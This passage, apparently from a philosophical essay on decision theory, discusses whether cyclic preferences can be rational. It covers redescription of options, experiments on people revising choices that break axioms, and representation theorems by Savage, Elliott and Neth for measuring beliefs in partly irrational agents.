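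Mamou objects that an agent can fail Dreier's test and still have sensible preferences. In Mamou's example, a traveller called Mauricette has the same cyclic preferences as Maurice but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to staying at home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. Nothing suggests that she would prefer staying at home to mountaineering under any description.

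This shows that the test has to match the explanation. Mauricette's reasons distinguish two versions of going to Rome, rather than two versions of staying home, so we should ask whether she would prefer Rome to home if Rome didn't make her homesick. Mamou thinks it would be too demanding to make agents check all such preferences before they could count as rational. But this is less of a problem for an interpreter, who can ask about the few preferences that a particular redescription implies.

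Filipović objects instead that Herb could pass the test. He might sincerely prefer Fiat-with-Renault to Volkswagen, and we would still think him irrational. But an interpreter could learn something from his answer. A share's return doesn't depend on which other share is on offer, so if Herb cares about the pairing, a high return isn't his only aim.

The philosopher Susan Hurley went further than Broome, arguing in *Natural Reasons* (1989) that we need evaluative constraints to attribute preferences at all. An agent's choices fit many descriptions of its options, and we can't identify the right one from formal axioms alone. We also have to assume that there could be some point in valuing what the agent values. On this view, if we can't see any point in caring whether A is offered with B or with C, we misinterpret the agent by splitting A into two options. But this limit is hard to apply to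 a pigeon or a program, which might respond to differences that would never matter to us.

Mamou would leave the question to a separate theory of how to describe decisions. In his view, decision theory assumes that the description contains everything relevant that the agent cares about. Maurice may have three options or four, but he can't claim both descriptions are complete.

This assumption matters in one of Tversky and Kahneman's framing experiments. Volunteers are told that a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most prefer a programme that saves 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same two programmes are described in terms of deaths, most prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to 400 certain deaths. Mamou points out that these preferences are inconsistent only if "being saved" and "not dying" mean the same to the volunteers, and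 if lives and deaths are all they care about.

Filipović replies that a complete description doesn't solve the emptiness problem. Herb cares about which shares appear together, so a complete description of his options would include the pairings.

### Explaining a cycle without removing it

An interpreter can sometimes make sense of a cycle without redescribing the options. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) describes Fred, who is choosing between pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 and saltimbocca for $6. Fred hardly notices an extra $2, so he prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti. But an extra $4 matters to him, so he prefers pizza to saltimbocca.

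Baumann explains this by comparing two meals at a time, first on taste and then on price, and adding up the differences. Fred prefers the first meal in a pair if the total is positive.

| Comparison | Difference in taste | Difference in price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti rather than pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca rather than spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza rather than saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

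The differences in taste add up in the ordinary way, but a $4 saving counts for far more than two savings of $2. The tenant choosing between three houses reasons similarly. We could remove Fred's cycle by splitting "saltimbocca" into separate options according to the cheaper meal he gives up, but we would lose the explanation of why the cycle arises. Baumann's numbers also imply that if the price of the pizza rose to $4, Fred should prefer saltimbocca to pizza, because the price difference would be only $2.

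Baumann contrasts Fred with Kurt, who prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana. Kurt cares only about taste, so his preferences can't be explained the way Fred's can. Baumann concludes that Kurt is irrational, if we can say that he has preferences among the fruits at all.

### A change of mind

The agent may also have changed its mind between choices. In 1955, Davidson, Suppes and the logician J. C. C. McKinsey treated a cycle as evidence that a person's ranking was irrational, but said they would reconsider if they learned that he had changed his mind after the first two choices.

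Adrian Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that this makes transitivity empty again, because someone who changes his mind after every choice can have a rational ranking at each moment, whatever he chooses.

Piper points out that we rely on assumptions about memory even when choices look consistent. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of the same book, Horace selects F over G and then G over H. He rejected G the first time and selected it the second, but we don't conclude that he changed his mind about G, because we assume he remembers his first choice and is now comparing G with a different option.

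A real change of mind should show up in later choices. Suppose an agent choosing between jams picks A over B, then B over C, then C over A. If it has come to like C best, it should pick C when the experimenter offers B and C again. If it gives the same three answers every time, whatever the order of the pairs, a change of mind could explain them only if the agent kept changing its mind and changing it back. A few lasting changes are more believable, especially if there is a possible cause, such as a bad jar of one of the jams.

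A single change of mind can't explain the three-option agent's majorities if the agent makes no mistakes and the three pairs come up evenly throughout. With only two rankings, the one it held for longer would determine all three majorities, but every ranking contradicts at least one of them. The agent must therefore have held at least three rankings and changed its mind at least twice. An experimenter could try to date those changes from the order of its choices.

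It can be hard to distinguish a change of mind from a stable preference over more finely described options. When Thoma drank coffee one day and tea the next, her flatmate could have thought her preference had changed overnight. He could rule out indifference if he knew that she would have made the same choices even if he had misplaced the drink she wanted. To test for a change of mind, he could ask her the day before what she would like on the morning of her meeting. If she already wanted tea, she had a stable preference for tea before meetings. If she asked for coffee but wanted tea that morning, she had probably changed her mind.

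### When to stop

Defenders of the constitutive view need redescription most, because if a cycle remains, they may have to deny that the agent has preferences among the options. But they have to say when to stop looking for a better description. If each card counted as a different outcome depending on which card it was offered against, the circular program's eleven cards would become 110 outcomes, and its choices would fit a ranking of them. If that were enough for coherence, the constitutive view would no longer rule out preferences in anything that chooses. The comparison with length would also be weaker. If physicists could treat a rod as a new object each time they compared it with another, "longer than" would never fail to be transitive, but they would learn nothing about the rod.

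Davidson's principle of charity limits redescription by requiring the interpreter to assume that the agent shares most of our values. The interpreter could then distinguish two kinds of big apple for the polite guest, but not 110 cards for the program. The agent's coherence would also depend partly on what interpreters find worth caring about, as it does on Hurley's account.

Someone who treats coherence as a norm has less need to redescribe the options, because they can treat a cycle of preferences as a fault in the agent. But if the norm rests on the money pump argument, redescription can undermine that argument. Maurice would pay a little to swap mountaineering for Rome, then a little more to swap Rome for home. When the dealer offers him mountaineering again, he regards staying home as cowardly, so he pays to swap back. He loses money even though his ranking of the four redescribed outcomes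 is transitive.

Broome thinks this is unfair to Maurice and compares it to stealing someone's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović answers that the dealer uses no knowledge that Maurice lacks, so if transitivity doesn't prevent this loss, the money pump can't justify transitivity. He suggests keeping to options that an agent can choose regardless of what else is on offer, such as home, Rome and mountaineering, and accepting that transitivity is not always required. This also fits how people trade, because nobody can sell Maurice "home, not cowardly" separately from the other offers.

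If coherence is only a working assumption, the interpreter can stop redescribing the options when a finer description yields no new predictions. Suppose A and C are the same jam in different jars, C is cheaper, and the agent seems to reject A because it looks overpriced beside C. If so, the agent should also reject A when the alternative is D, the same jam in another cheap jar. If it does, the interpreter has good reason to treat A beside a cheaper copy as a different option. If it chooses A over D, the interpreter should return to the three original options and look for another explanation of the cycle.

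## Letting the agent reconsider

When no finer description explains a cycle, an interpreter can show the agent its choices and ask whether it wants to change any. The economist Itzhak Gilboa calls behaviour irrational if he could hope to change it by explaining the theory to the person. If people tend to correct their lapses, as Føllesdal believed, we should expect most of them to change at least one choice.

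The statistician Leonard Savage did this exercise himself. He wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error by reversing one of his preferences. He added that in an important sense preferences can't be in error, because they are entirely subjective.

An interpreter can try this with someone else by putting the conflicting choices side by side and explaining the axiom they violate, without recommending it. The agent can then change a choice, reject the axiom, do both, or leave everything as it is. But the agent may change a choice because they think the interpreter wants them to.

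Experiments of this kind began in the 1960s. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that MacCrimmon's 1968 study suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct their violations of it. But when Slovic and Tversky gave people explicit arguments for independence in 1974, violations persisted. Bayle and colleagues criticise the early studies for small samples, weak or missing incentives, and sometimes letting the experimenter guide the revisions.

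### Endorsing a rule before breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to separate endorsement from compliance. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, first decided which of 18 rules could make choices for them. Coloured circles stood for unknown gambles. If a subject adopted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, she would automatically get A rather than C. Without the rule, she would choose between A and C herself. These decisions could determine her earnings, so she had a reason not to adopt a rule just to please the experimenters.

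Six of the rules were axioms, six were the same axioms reversed, and six were meaningless. Reversed transitivity gave C to anyone who had chosen A over B and B over C. People who adopted rules only out of obedience, or to avoid the effort of choosing, should have adopted the reversed rules as well, but few did. 83% of the subjects adopted transitivity and 11% adopted its reverse, while 83% adopted independence and 14% adopted its reverse.

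The subjects then made 33 choices between gambles, many taken from earlier studies that had found violations. Adopting an axiom didn't help them follow it. They violated axioms they had adopted 30% of the time and other axioms 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Finally, the subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their choices between gambles. They learned only that the rule implied a different choice. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Across all six axioms, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% and did neither in 37%. The results for transitivity and independence were very different.

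| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the gambles to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Made some other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Reversed transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Reversed independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |

The reversed rules measure how often people change their gambles merely because they are told they have broken a rule. Such compliance can't explain much of the change for transitivity, since nobody changed their gambles to fit the reversed rule. It might explain most of the changes for independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people, who changed their gambles to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts and to fit its reverse in 31%.

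More reflective people were no more likely to favor the independence axiom. When online subjects' choices between gambles conflicted with the axiom, those who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit it 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. Those who scored above average changed their choices 27% of the time and dropped the axiom 30% of the time. If reflection led people to accept independence, we would expect the opposite pattern.

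Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data because pooling the conflicts had given extra weight to people with many violations and to axioms with many questions. They compared each axiom with its reverse and found that people clearly favoured the axiom in only two cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second requires someone who picks one option from three to pick it again when one of the others is no longer available.

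They then tested independence of irrelevant alternatives on 451 new subjects online. On average, subjects corrected 21% of their violations of the axiom and only 7% of their violations of its reverse. However, 78% of the subjects had adopted the axiom and 51% had adopted its reverse, so at least 29% had adopted both, although the two rules lead to opposite choices. Adopting a rule in an online study is therefore weak evidence that someone endorses it.

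Other experimenters argue with their subjects more directly. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck, who first ask participants to endorse abstract rules, with Humphrey and Kruse, who confront participants without this step. According to Bayle and colleagues, Humphrey and Kruse found in two large studies that people kept violating independence even after reading Savage's arguments for it.

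Bayle and colleagues take this to suggest that people reject independence. But Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects dropped it in only 16% of conflicts, though anyone who rejected it could have done so. Bayle and colleagues also suggest that independence is hard to apply, because it involves gambles whose prizes are themselves gambles, so people may not recognise that they have violated it. This explanation fits the results better. Some subjects may also have been tired. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to make their own choices, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

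The good result for transitivity is also limited. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the three tests of transitivity, one gamble was clearly better than the others, so the violations were probably due to inattention. People's willingness to correct such slips tells us little about the tenant, who has a reason for each of her preferences among the three houses.

### What reasoning can repair

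Even someone who wants to get rid of a cycle may not be able to do it by reasoning. John Broome describes reasoning as a conscious process in which some of a person's attitudes lead her, by a rule she follows, to form a new one. For example, someone who intends to swim and believes that swimming requires undressing may form the intention to undress. In *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018) formalize this account by representing a mind as a set of attitudes, to which a reasoning rule adds an attitude if certain others are present. No rule removes an attitude, because Broome thinks that nobody can reason their way to *not* having one.

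Reasoning of this kind works well for transitivity. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C, a rule can add the missing preference. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, for any theory of rationality, some set of rules satisfies all its requirements of this "if you have these attitudes, have that one" form. These rules also never make a consistent mind inconsistent.

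Reasoning can't satisfy a requirement that forbids a combination of attitudes, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent that has all three preferences will still have them however many attitudes it adds.

Completeness is also difficult because a rule that fills a gap in an agent's preferences can create a cycle. The rule "always prefer A to B" does this to an agent that already prefers B to C and C to A. Dietrich and colleagues prove that any set of rules that guarantees completeness will make some consistent minds inconsistent, as long as each attitude that could fill a gap could also conflict with others.

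Suppose the three-option agent really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and tries to fix this by applying transitivity. It adds the preferences that transitivity requires but keeps the old ones, so, like Levi's agent, it prefers each option in every pair to the other. Because it prefers A to B and B to A, it must also prefer A to A. Its preferences are now transitive, but the agent can't use them to choose.

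The agent needs to lose a preference, and Dietrich and colleagues think reasoning can help indirectly. It might remove the grounds for a preference or produce a new attitude that displaces an old one. If A, B and C are jams, and the agent prefers C to A because a jar of C costs less, the agent may work out that the jar is also smaller and that C costs more per spoonful. Its preference for C over A may then disappear, although no rule removed it.

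This limit on reasoning depends on Broome's definition. Someone who thinks "so I'll stop preferring C to A" is good reasoning can reject the model, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects did change their choices. But transitivity didn't determine which choice they should change. To understand what the change means, an interpreter should ask why the agent gave up that preference and kept the others.

### Cycles that survive argument

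In *Rational choice*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that some agents may have no reason to give up a cycle. Like Gilboa, he wants a theory of rationality that could persuade the people it criticises. He counts an agent as irrational only if its own choices in some series of decisions could lead to an outcome it would not have accepted from all those available at the start.

In one of his examples, a party guest wants exactly one glass of wine when she considers every possible amount, but always takes the larger amount when she has only two to choose from. The host offers her one glass and, if she accepts, a second. She would accept the second too, so she ends up with either two glasses or none. She can see that something is wrong with this without accepting any axiom, and if she foresees it, she may ask the host to limit her to one glass.

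Let T be a series of decisions and T* the set of outcomes it could lead to. C(T*) is the set of outcomes that the agent would accept in a direct choice from T*, and C*(T) is the set of outcomes that the agent's own choices in T could bring about. Ahmed's condition is that C*(T) ⊆ C(T*) for every T, which means that the agent would have accepted any outcome it might end up with in a direct choice from T*.

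Whether a cycle can meet this condition depends on what the agent would choose from all three options. Suppose an agent always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, but would accept only A when all three are available. We can frustrate it by first making it choose between two menus, one with A and C and the other with B and C. It would take C from the first menu or B from the second, so it would miss A whichever menu it chose.

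If the agent would accept either A or B when offered all three, these menus are harmless. It can choose the menu with B and C, take B and be satisfied. An agent with this cycle can always avoid frustration if it would accept at least two of the three options and picks its menus carefully.

Davidson's tenant fails this test, because she says she would take the large house if all three were available. Suppose one agency offers the large and small houses, another offers the medium and small ones, and she can visit only one agency. She would rent the small house from the first or the medium house from the second. Only her own choices keep her from the large house. This gives her a reason to reconsider that doesn't assume transitivity, the kind of reason Davidson had trouble finding. But if she would have been happy with either the large or the medium house, Ahmed would not object to her cycle.

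Ahmed treats money pumps the same way. The stamp collector who pays for three swaps and gets her original stamp back would rather have kept the stamp and the money. For Ahmed, this is a problem only if she would have rejected that result given a choice among all the possible ones. In that case, if the dealer will make only three offers, she can be sure of avoiding the result by refusing the first.

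The test is stricter about independence. Ahmed extends it to uncertain outcomes and argues that it rules out violations of a principle close to independence. His argument applies to the Allais problem if the organiser announces in advance whether the winning ticket is one of the last eleven. If it is, the person chooses between a sure million and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. She faces the same choice whether the other 89 tickets would have paid a million or nothing.

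If she takes the sure million, her plan for the second Allais problem amounts to the 11% chance of a million, which she would have rejected at the start. If she takes the risk, her plan for the first problem amounts to the gamble she would have rejected there. She could reply that regret makes the two choices different, but then she would be redescribing the outcomes again.

Ahmed's verdicts are nearly the opposite of the experimental results. Transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives were the two axioms that people clearly favoured over their reverses when they revised their choices, but his test allows some violations of both. People often kept their violations of independence, but his test does not allow them. He admits it is odd that rationality should require something as unobvious as Savage's principle but not transitivity.

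Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people a rule they had broken, not a series of decisions in which they would frustrate their own aims, so these findings don't refute Ahmed. A better experiment would give the two-stage Allais problem to people who had already refused to change their answers. Ahmed's test also leaves out the desire to follow transitivity itself, which matters to many people. Someone with that desire has a reason to remove a cycle even if it would never leave her worse off.

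### Uncovering a preference or forming one

Suppose the three-option agent reviews its past choices and decides to choose A over C from now on. Nielsen and Rehbeck would treat the revised choice as a better guide to its preferences because the agent made it with more information. But the agent may not have preferred A to C before. It chose C too often for carelessness to be the explanation, so unless something had misled it about C, it probably formed the preference when it saw that its choices conflicted.

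One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online subjects said that the choices that conflicted with the rule had been the hardest to make, and in the end used the rule to decide all of them. Someone in that position uses an axiom to settle a question they had not settled for themselves.

An experimenter could look for signs that people are forming a ranking on the spot, rather than uncovering one they already had, by varying how the conflict appears on the screen. Half the subjects could see a cycle that begins with A over B, and the other half the same cycle beginning with C over A. If people are uncovering an existing ranking, they should mostly arrive at it whichever version they see, and it should agree with the choices they had made most consistently before. If the starting point affects which preference they give up, at least some of them are forming a ranking on the spot. The experiment would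 also need a group that repeats the choices without seeing the conflict, since Davidson and Carlsmith's subjects became consistent without any explanation.

A revised ranking can be a good guide to later choices even if the agent has only just formed it. But it would be wrong to use that ranking to explain the agent's earlier choices, or to say that they failed to get the agent what it wanted.

If the tenant understands that her choices form a cycle, rejects transitivity as a rule for them and goes on choosing as before, the interpreter should attribute cyclic preferences to her. Davidson's reply is that she already accepts transitivity because everyone with attitudes does, but this would contradict what she sincerely says. Such people may be rare. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, only two of the 41 conflicts over transitivity ended with subjects dropping the axiom and keeping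 their choices between gambles.

If she keeps both the rule and the choices, the interpreter should first ask again on another day and with different houses, to check whether she was tired or had misunderstood. If she still keeps both, she has cyclic preferences that are faulty by a standard she accepts. The interpreter could then use Ahmed's menus to show her whether the fault might leave her without a house she wants.

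Dietrich and colleagues suggest that an agent's choices may also depend on context because it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Something automatic, such as which option catches its attention, then settles each choice. The three-option agent might be like this. Its percentages would measure how strongly various features of the trials influence its choices, and they could stay the same for thousands of trials without revealing a preference. A behaviourist would object that a stable tendency to choose A over B is all a preference is, especially if the agent would pay a little extra for A. If preferences are instead states of mind, the agent's refusal to revise its choices doesn't settle whether it has any, because an agent with no preferences among A, B and C has nothing to correct.

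## Measuring beliefs and preferences with weaker axioms

An agent whose preferences remain cyclic after every check and argument may still have orderly attitudes about other things. The tenant whose preferences among three houses form a cycle presumably has some idea how likely her rent is to rise and how much more she would pay for a garden. But the best-known methods of assigning numbers to these attitudes assume that all of a person's preferences satisfy the coherence axioms, so they cannot be applied to her because of that one cycle. Some philosophers have looked for methods that make weaker assumptions.

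### What Savage's theorem measures

Ramsey's method measures utilities first and beliefs second. Savage showed that an experimenter can start with beliefs instead, knowing only that the agent prefers one prize to another. Suppose a woman prefers $10 to nothing, and would rather have a ticket that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow than one that pays $10 if her train is late. We can infer that she thinks rain is more likely than a late train.

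To get a number, the experimenter compares rain with a set of events that she considers equally likely to one another. Suppose she thinks this of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 307 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 308 of them than on rain, her probability for rain is between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.3. More tosses would give a more precise figure. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) compares this procedure to estimating the area of a shape by drawing finer and finer grids over it and counting the squares.

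In Savage's theorem, the agent chooses between acts, and each act determines what the agent will get in every possible state of the world. His main axioms say that:

- The agent's preferences among acts are complete and transitive.
- If two acts have the same result in some states, those states make no difference to which act the agent prefers. Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and it plays the role of the independence axiom.
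- The agent ranks outcomes in the same way whatever the state.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prizes.
- The agent prefers at least one outcome to another.
- The agent can divide up the possibilities very finely, for example by considering a long enough series of coin tosses.

If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can describe it as always preferring the act with the higher expected utility. Its preferences determine a single probability function, and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

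People who give the popular answers to the Allais problem violate the sure-thing principle, so we cannot use the theorem to attribute probabilities to them. Neth finds it hard to believe that they have none, because they presumably rely on their degrees of belief when they compare the gambles.

### Two descriptions of the same preferences

Even if an agent satisfies every axiom, its preferences determine unique probabilities only if we assume that its beliefs obey the laws of probability and that it maximises expected utility. Zynda (2000) points out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that without these assumptions, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

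Suppose we measure the woman's beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10, where her degree of belief b is nine times her probability p, plus one. Her probability of 0.3 for rain becomes 3.7, and her 0.7 for a dry day becomes 7.3. We also change the rule of choice, so that we evaluate an act by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by b − 1 and adding up the results. Since b − 1 equals 9p, every act gets nine times its expected utility, and the ranking of acts stays the same.

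| Option | Expected utility | Value under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| A prize with a utility of 10 if it rains, otherwise 0 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 | 2.7 × 10 + 6.3 × 0 = 27 |
| A prize with a utility of 2 for certain | 1 × 2 = 2 | 9 × 2 = 18 |

She will take the bet on rain under both rules. But her degrees of belief in rain and in a dry day now add up to 11, although 10 stands for certainty. So we can't infer from her preferences that her beliefs obey the laws of probability. Zynda concludes that being describable as having probabilities is different from having them.

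One could reply that the two scales differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that the range from 0 to 1 is just a convention for representing strength of belief. According to *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, anyone who thinks degrees of belief are real faces an open question about whether such alternatives describe different psychologies or the same one in different ways.

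The reply works for the scale from 1 to 10, because we can convert every number back. But some pairs of descriptions seem to differ in substance. One person might be 30% confident of rain and bet accordingly, while another is 50% confident but gives rain a weight of only 0.3 when she chooses. Their choices could match exactly. To tell them apart, we would need other evidence, such as what they say about the weather.

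### Can a theorem say what beliefs are?

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, make a similar objection to philosophers who use these theorems to define degrees of belief and utilities. Describing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic wouldn't make it one. Likewise, a person whose preferences look like those of an expected utility maximiser may have reached them in some other way.

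In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers a plan that will keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem gives him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, and these no longer describe his beliefs and desires.

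One might object that nobody could be in such a state, because beliefs and desires have to guide preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an assumption about the mind that the theorem doesn't supply. They also argue that the assumption linking the theorem's numbers to people's attitudes is unjustified if it is a factual claim, and that if it isn't, the resulting definition is uninteresting.

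They argue against the factual claim partly on the grounds that people often don't maximise expected utility, for example when they give in to temptation. They also argue that beliefs are connected to much besides preference. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. Since beliefs also interact with emotion, perception and memory, it would be surprising if preferences alone determined them.

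In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) starts with a probability function that doesn't come from preferences and derives norms for preference from it. This avoids the problem, but it doesn't help an interpreter who has only an agent's choices as evidence.

The best reply to Meacham and Weisberg is to say exactly which factual assumptions a representation theorem needs, and then weaken them enough to be plausible. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, takes this approach. To infer a person's attitudes from her preferences, we have to show that her preferences satisfy the axioms, that she follows the theorem's rule of choice, and that her attitudes are of the kind the theorem describes. Elliott agrees with Meacham and Weisberg that existing theorems fall well short of this for ordinary people, but sees no argument that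 a better theorem is impossible. A person who is very bad at evaluating complicated investments may still come close to maximising expected utility when she chooses between simple bets.

Elliott also denies that preferences settle all the facts about belief, because beliefs respond to perception and reasoning as well as guiding choice. An interpreter could therefore look at how Holmes reacts to news about Adler as well as his plans. This reply gives up on defining beliefs by preferences alone, but an interpreter can still use preferences to measure beliefs. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have often failed to separate measuring beliefs and desires from justifying claims about how rational beliefs and desires behave.

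### Elliott's frequently irrational agents

Elliott's own theorem places conditions only on choices among outcomes and simple gambles that give one outcome if a proposition is true and another if it is false. One of the gambles in the Allais problem has three possible prizes, so the theorem doesn't cover it and the problem doesn't arise.

Elliott builds a scale of utility much as Ramsey did. The agent's degree of belief in a proposition P then depends on where a gamble on P falls between its two outcomes:

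belief in P = (utility of the gamble − utility of the worse outcome) / (utility of the better outcome − utility of the worse outcome).

If the better outcome has a utility of 1, the worse one 0 and the gamble 0.75, the agent believes P to degree 0.75.

Several familiar axioms remain. Within this limited range, the agent's preferences must be complete and transitive. The agent can't prefer a gamble to the better of its outcomes. If it thinks two propositions are equivalent, it must treat gambles on them alike. All its gambles on P must imply the same degree of belief in P. Other axioms require enough outcomes and gambles to build the scale.

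Elliott drops the requirements that the agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability, that it sees everything that follows from its beliefs, and that it maximises expected utility in every choice. This allows for badly incoherent beliefs. Suppose a woman values a gamble on rain at 0.75 and a gamble on "rain or snow" at 0.25, where the better outcome is again worth 1 and the worse one 0. She then believes to degree 0.75 that it will rain, but only to degree 0.25 that it will rain or snow, even though "rain or snow" is true whenever "rain" is.

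The theorem can also assign someone less than full belief in a logical truth, so it could describe the mathematicians who couldn't settle Goldbach's conjecture. The agent's beliefs are still partly coherent, because the degrees of belief in P and in its negation always add up to 1, and propositions that the agent considers equivalent get the same degree of belief.

As in Savage's theorem, only one set of degrees of belief fits the agent's preferences, and the utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. But this assumes that the agent maximises expected utility in simple gambles and neither likes nor dislikes risk. Zynda's point still applies, because the same preferences could fit different degrees of belief under a different rule of choice.

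Elliott thinks the least plausible axiom is the one requiring all gambles on P to imply the same degree of belief. It requires great precision from the agent, and it brings back a limited form of independence. Without this axiom, the theorem gives a range for the degree of belief instead of a single number. Suppose a woman values one gamble on rain halfway between its two outcomes, and another only a quarter of the way from its worse outcome to its better one. If these are her only gambles on rain, the range runs from 0.25 to 0.5. She may have a precise degree of belief in this range and apply it inconsistently, or her belief may be imprecise.

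Elliott also suggests a way to relax completeness. If an agent can't compare some outcomes, we can consider every way of filling the gaps that satisfies the axioms, and give each outcome the set of utilities it has across all of them.

Even so, an interpreter can't start from preferences alone. She also has to know which propositions the agent has beliefs about, and which of them it thinks imply others. She needs the implications because each outcome in Elliott's gambles must, in the agent's view, imply the condition for getting it. Preferences provide some evidence about which implications the agent accepts. Where that evidence is inconclusive, Elliott suggests assuming that the agent is usually right about what implies what. This assumption is a form of the principle of charity, so Davidson could say that the theorem still relies on his method.

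### Neth's partly irrational agents

Neth's theorem builds on Savage's idea that people prefer to bet on the more likely event when they want the better prize. Its axioms restrict only preferences among bets with two prizes, one better than the other. The table lists the six axioms, each with an example of someone who violates it.

| Axiom | What it requires | Who violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome Independence | Which event you would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prizes | Someone who would rather bet on rain for $1 but on a late train for $2 |
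| Non-Degeneracy | You prefer at least one outcome to another | A Zen monk who is indifferent to everything |
| Restricted Ordering | Your preferences among bets with the same two prizes are complete and transitive | Someone with no view on whether rain tomorrow is more likely than life on Mars |
| Certain Prize | You never prefer a bet to getting its better prize for certain, or the worse prize for certain to the bet | Someone who enjoys the thrill of gambling |
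| Alternative Prize | Adding the same extra way to win to two bets doesn't change which you prefer | Someone who dislikes unknown odds |
| Event Richness | You can divide up the possibilities as finely as Savage requires | Someone who distinguishes only a limited number of possibilities |

If an agent satisfies these axioms, exactly one probability function matches its judgements about which events are more likely. Unlike Elliott's theorem, this one requires those judgements to obey the laws of probability. But Neth replaces the sure-thing principle with the weaker Certain Prize and Alternative Prize axioms, and doesn't require preferences in general to be complete or transitive. The theorem produces no utilities, so it works even for an agent that only distinguishes a good outcome from a bad one.

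Neth illustrates the method with an urn of red, yellow and black marbles. Ann likes money, and she would rather win $1 if the next marble is red than if it is black, so she must think red is more likely than black. Now she has to choose between two more complicated bets.

| | Red | Yellow | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | $1 | $2 | nothing |
| Second bet | nothing | $2 | $1 |

The two bets pay the same on yellow, so Ann should choose the first, which pays $1 on the colour she thinks more likely. She might choose the second anyway. Neth's axioms allow this, because each of these bets has three possible payoffs.

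Neth describes a 1998 experiment in which Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete found a similar mistake. One gamble offered a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The other offered a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96. Most people chose the second gamble, even though the first gave them at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more.

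Because Neth can measure Ann's beliefs even if she makes such mistakes, he can advise her to take the first bet. We can't use Ramsey's and Savage's theorems to give this kind of advice, because they let us measure people's probabilities only if those people already maximise expected utility and so don't need it.

Beliefs are harder to measure when someone dislikes unknown odds, as in an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Suppose an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. She would rather bet on red than on black, because she knows how many red marbles there are. But she would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because she knows that 60 marbles are black or yellow. The first preference implies that she thinks red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse. Neth proves that no probability function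 can match the judgements of anyone who violates one of the first five axioms, so measuring her beliefs would take a very different method.

Neth favours the view that people really do think some events more likely than others, and that numerical probabilities are only a way of describing these comparisons. On this view, Zynda's scale from 1 to 10 is harmless, because it describes the same comparisons as the ordinary scale from 0 to 1.

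### How much structure is left?

| | Savage | Elliott | Neth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which preferences must be complete and transitive? | All of them | Those among outcomes and simple gambles | Those among bets with the same two prizes |
| Can beliefs violate the laws of probability? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it measure utility? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it allow the popular Allais answers? | No | Yes | Yes |

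Elliott's and Neth's theorems count strongly against the claim that an agent must satisfy all the usual axioms before we can measure its attitudes numerically. Davidson was right that measurement needs structure, but it needs much less than Ramsey's method suggested, and only a small part of the agent's preferences has to have that structure.

Elliott's and Neth's theorems set different minimums of coherence, and each covers agents that the other excludes. Elliott's allows an agent to think rain more likely than "rain or snow", while Neth's allows cyclic preferences among outcomes. So the theorems don't reveal a single minimum that a defender of the constitutive view could use, and failing the conditions of one of them doesn't show that an agent has no attitudes.

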